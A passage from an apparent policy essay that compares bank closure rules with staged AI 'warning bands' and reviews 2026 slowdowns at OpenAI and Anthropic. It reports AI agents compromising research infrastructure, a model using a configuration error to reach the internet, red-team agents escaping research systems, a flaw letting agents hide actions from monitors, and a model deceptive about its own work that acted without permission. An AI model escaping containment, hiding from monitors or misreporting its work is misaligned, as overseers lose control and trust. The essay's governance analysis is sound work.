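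The hard stop at the bottom worked better than the steps above it. Officials told GAO that the closure rule helped state regulators shut failing banks despite heavy pressure to wait. The 90 days' notice also gave possible buyers time to examine a bank, which led to higher bids. The stop was less firm for the largest banks, which some officials and an industry group thought were more likely to get government aid or extra time. An AI regulator could face the same pressure to make an exception for the largest developer.

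### Measures that move first

The bank evidence means that even well-spaced bands for an AI risk allowance will fail if the count falls only after the danger has grown. The regulator can allow for a known lag by adding it to the lead time. If assessors take eight weeks to count the units developers have used and the response takes another eight, developers use 16 units between actually crossing the line and the response taking effect. The line in the first example then moves from 16 units to 24. A one-year lag would add 52 units, so raising the line soon becomes impractical as the lag grows.

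The count could also fall several bands at once, as capital did at many banks. Suppose an accident reveals that five earlier releases each used 10 units instead of the 6 that assessors had estimated. The count would drop by 20 units in a day, even with no new releases. An industry with 38 units left would move from the second band to the third, with 18 left.

Bank reformers have mostly proposed watching a measure that changes sooner than capital. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers for early and forceful action, and 23 of the 29 specialists it surveyed wanted to modify the ladder of capital thresholds. *Fixing prompt corrective action* (Kupiec, 2016) favours a ratio that outsiders could also follow, based on loans and other assets that have stopped paying.

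For AI, earlier signs might include a model evading its monitors during internal work, users defeating a safeguard, or a developer cutting its tests short. These signs don't measure the probability of catastrophe, but each might appear before assessors raise their estimates. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes a reporting system alongside its risk scores. People would report problems to a coordinator, who would work with those able to defend against them. These reports could supply some of the signs.

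More triggers bring more false alarms. If a regulator watches five independent signs, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm that quarter is about 23%. That rate would be intolerable if every alarm stopped the industry, but acceptable if an alarm brought only closer scrutiny and a few extra weeks of tests. The early signs therefore suit the first band, which should start automatically so that a warning does not sit on a watch list for 631 days.

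Developers might respond by looking less hard for problems or reporting fewer of them. Banks report much of the data that supervisors use, but examiners also visit and inspect the loans. Similarly, the evaluators inside each AI company could record signs of problems themselves, and the penalty for hiding an incident should be much larger than the burden of entering a stricter band.

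## What the staged slowdowns of 2026 show

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in steps during 2026. Their choices show which restrictions a developer will accept while its rivals continue, although no regulator required the slowdowns and neither company was measuring its work against a risk allowance.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's slowdown began on 20 July. That day, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down a service it used for training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company then paused any use of frontier models in its research clusters that involved running code or tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a limited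 way to run code, and then decided case by case which work could resume.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This kind of training rewards a model for the behaviour its developers want. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, while other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

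OpenAI imposed a second round of restrictions on 7 August, when it decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It required its strictest security for all work on Astra, and much of that work stayed paused until engineers could move it to safer systems, starting with safety and alignment research. The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence that its models behaved as intended. It did not say how much evidence would be enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented the restrictions as part of a general tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the July breach.

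Forkast reported in August that Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's work on safety and alignment, had said, "We are very far from everything running back to normal." But OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and released Astra six days later.

The next pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. It resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed.

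Training resumed without internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published three weeks after the restart, describes the new offline systems. But OpenAI itself judged whether its repairs were good enough. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the patches when they reported on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

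During the September pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it also continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

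OpenAI still hopes to train the same base model further to build later models, so it gave up one release but kept most of the work behind it. Sam Altman described the cancellation as a normal decision about a model that would not have been good for users. If so, the company had a commercial reason to cancel as well as a safety one.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's first steps also followed security failures. In late July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

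Anthropic took a larger step in the autumn, when it moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved, and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

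Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the delay, though far from all of it (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). He said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

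The same essay disclosed two other restrictions. Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and it had limited internal use of one frontier model pending further testing. Models already on sale remained on sale, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released on 9 November. Diario TI reports that Amodei calls the measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

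In every step below, the company that imposed the restriction also decided when to lift it.

| Step | Trigger | What continued | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July: research use of frontier models and some training | Agents compromised its systems | Other research and products | Tighter security, judged case by case |
| OpenAI, August: much Astra work and the largest training run | Tests of Astra's cyber abilities | Smaller runs, with safety work first to move | Safer systems and more evidence of alignment |
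| OpenAI, September: training and internal use of its most capable models | A model reached the internet | Sales of released models | Repairs, offline training and better monitoring |
| OpenAI, September: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and acting without permission | Plans to train the same base model further | None, because it cancelled the release |
| Anthropic, summer: external cyber evaluations and some training environments | Probably the breaches during tests | Not disclosed in detail | Not disclosed in detail |
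| Anthropic, November: pretraining of the next model | None, by its own account | Smaller-scale research | Satisfactory progress on safety and security |
| Anthropic, by 30 November: general release of new frontier models | Weak misuse classifiers | Sales of existing models | Better classifiers |

The companies disclosed little about who made these decisions internally. In guidelines published in late September, OpenAI asks for frontier training to be approved by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that approval doesn't rest with one level of management.

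### Steps without a schedule

Like warning bands, these restrictions were partial and varied with the danger. OpenAI stopped the riskiest work first and let safety research resume early, which is roughly what a well-designed band would do. But in July it started with a broad halt and then relaxed it, whereas bands tighten as an allowance runs down.

The slowdowns also had different triggers from a risk allowance. Incidents and test results set off most of the steps, and the September incident no longer restricted OpenAI once it had repaired its systems. Under a risk allowance, the risk from that incident would have counted against the total until the end of the year. The slowdowns therefore provide no evidence about how companies behave as a running total approaches its limit.

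The slowdowns also can't show whether a known trigger causes a rush. OpenAI announced its two-week pause after it had ended, and the September pause began on the day of the incident, so nobody had a deadline to beat. Anthropic's release of two models three weeks before it disclosed its pause on new ones looks most like a rush, but Anthropic didn't say when that pause began, and it had chosen the date itself. A company that sets its own pause can finish a release first, which costs it much less than stopping just before one. A regulator's trigger would apply regardless of the company's release schedule.

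The episodes do offer some evidence on two other questions about bands, the first being whether developers shift their work when a rule stops only part of it. Amodei's expectation that smaller experiments will recover some of the lost time suggests they do. A team that can't start pretraining can still improve its methods, and may then train a better model when it starts. A band that postpones one stage of development by six weeks will therefore slow progress by less than six weeks.

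The other question is how short the lead time can be. OpenAI's technical report dates the Hugging Face attack to 11–13 July, so the company took at least a week to respond with a shutdown. By 18 August it was aiming to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm.

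If the system works, a regulator could leave almost no margin for delay in responding to this kind of danger. But OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. Monitors also catch only activity that is visible to them, and the weakness that METR and Redwood found would have let agents hide from them.

### What rivals did

OpenAI's rivals did not pause when it did. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. The launch was almost certainly not a response to the pause, since a company can't prepare one in two days, but Anthropic did not postpone it.

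Mowshowitz then suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing nothing at or above the level of Opus 5.5 until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own models or someone else caught up. He thought Opus 5.5 had given Anthropic a clear enough lead to do this. Anthropic released the smaller Haiku 5.5 in October and updated its top models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November.

Google also continued, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted news article. Google claimed that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an independent index of coding agents. Rojas also describes frequent updates from Google and OpenAI during the year. These releases show that a developer that pauses alone can't expect others to wait. They don't show that the pauses made anyone speed up, because the companies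 had probably planned the releases long before.

According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI complained about this on 30 November, saying that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Anthropic had embedded evaluators by then, and both companies were publishing more about their safeguards, but neither could see the other's training schedule.

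Competition law makes it harder for companies to solve the problem by agreement. Mowshowitz asked Anthropic to hold back without announcing it, because a public commitment might cause legal trouble. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which might at least let them compare safeguards.

A government can impose a restriction without raising this problem, but restricting a single company creates a different problem. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for the whole industry, not just one company.

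### Whether anyone can check a delay

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. The company is the only source for both the plan and the delay. A move from November to January could mean a delay of anywhere from less than five weeks to thirteen, depending on the days, and Anthropic has said only that it will be at least six weeks.

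One useful piece of evidence, Anthropic's share prospectus filed on 26 October, predates the essay. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights. Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to its business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic rescheduled something.

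Anthropic disclosed the delay in a filing before November began, so it didn't invent a safety reason afterwards to excuse a missed start. But the filing can't show whether the November date was realistic. A company that expected its chips or data to arrive late could postpone training, citing safety as the reason, and lose nothing.

Outside evaluators with access to internal plans and computing logs could settle more of this than investors can. They could confirm when a company had intended to start a run, whether it had the chips ready, and when the run began. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, a period that includes the filing of the prospectus, but its published findings were about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public would have to trust the evaluators' conclusion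 on a delay without seeing the records.

Pauses on release are much easier to check than pauses on training or internal use, which leave no sign a customer could see. OpenAI's cancelled model was due in October, and a customer could tell by November that it hadn't appeared.

A regulator can avoid part of the problem by writing rules that don't depend on a company's plans. A rule that delays training by six weeks gives each company a reason to plan an earlier start than it expects to make. A waiting period that begins when a model finishes training removes that incentive, although evaluators still need to confirm the finishing date. The regulator should also set the conditions for restarting in advance. Mowshowitz warns that companies could game even required risk reports if they ignored the spirit of the exercise, and a condition such as being satisfied with progress is easier to game than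 a report.

### Affordable steps and the race

The slowdowns support an optimistic argument for bands, because companies seem more willing to take a limited step on their own than to promise a large one that depends on everybody else. In February, Anthropic gave up its general pledge to pause because it could not see itself stopping alone. In June, according to Tech Trenches, it offered to slow down only if every competitor did the same. But in November it accepted a restriction smaller than a pause without asking rivals to match it.

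The steps slowed the companies down. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Amodei referred to "costly delays" at Anthropic, Eadicicco reports. Amodei has also said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead. A four-month delay to a flagship product is hard to dismiss, even though companies have an interest in describing their sacrifices as large.

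Anthropic's share price is weaker evidence that caution is affordable. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's essay. But a major index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. Investors could also already read about the training delay in the prospectus a month earlier, so we can't infer much from the rise about what they thought the delay would cost.

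Critics see the same modest burden as proof that the steps are too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He wants the car to stop, and he already thought Amodei's first essay was inadequate when he took it as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h. After reading the second essay, and especially its 14-day waiting period, he revised that figure to 85 km/h.

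In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress would "still seem fast" after a slowdown, and he continues to call a full pause infeasible and undesirable. OpenAI also kept its goal of building an automated AI researcher, which it repeated in *Research acceleration* (2026) between its two pauses.

The delays appear small compared with the acceleration that METR found. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, within a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A company that works at twice its old pace but loses six full weeks of the year still makes as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it once made in 92. Even at 1.3 times the old pace, it makes nearly 60 weeks' worth. This example exaggerates the effect of Anthropic's delay, because much of Anthropic's research never stopped.

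Amodei is still right that six weeks is a long time for a company in a close race. If Anthropic leads its nearest American rival by three months, the delay could use up nearly half of that lead. But if the rival keeps going, the most advanced model in the world may arrive only slightly later, or no later at all. A delay by one company can therefore hurt that company's position without doing much for anyone's safety.

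This favours warning bands that bind every frontier developer at once, although American companies would still lose some of their lead over Chinese models unless China slowed down too. Amodei estimates that lead at six to twelve months in most cases, so a six-week delay would erase about an eighth to a quarter of it.
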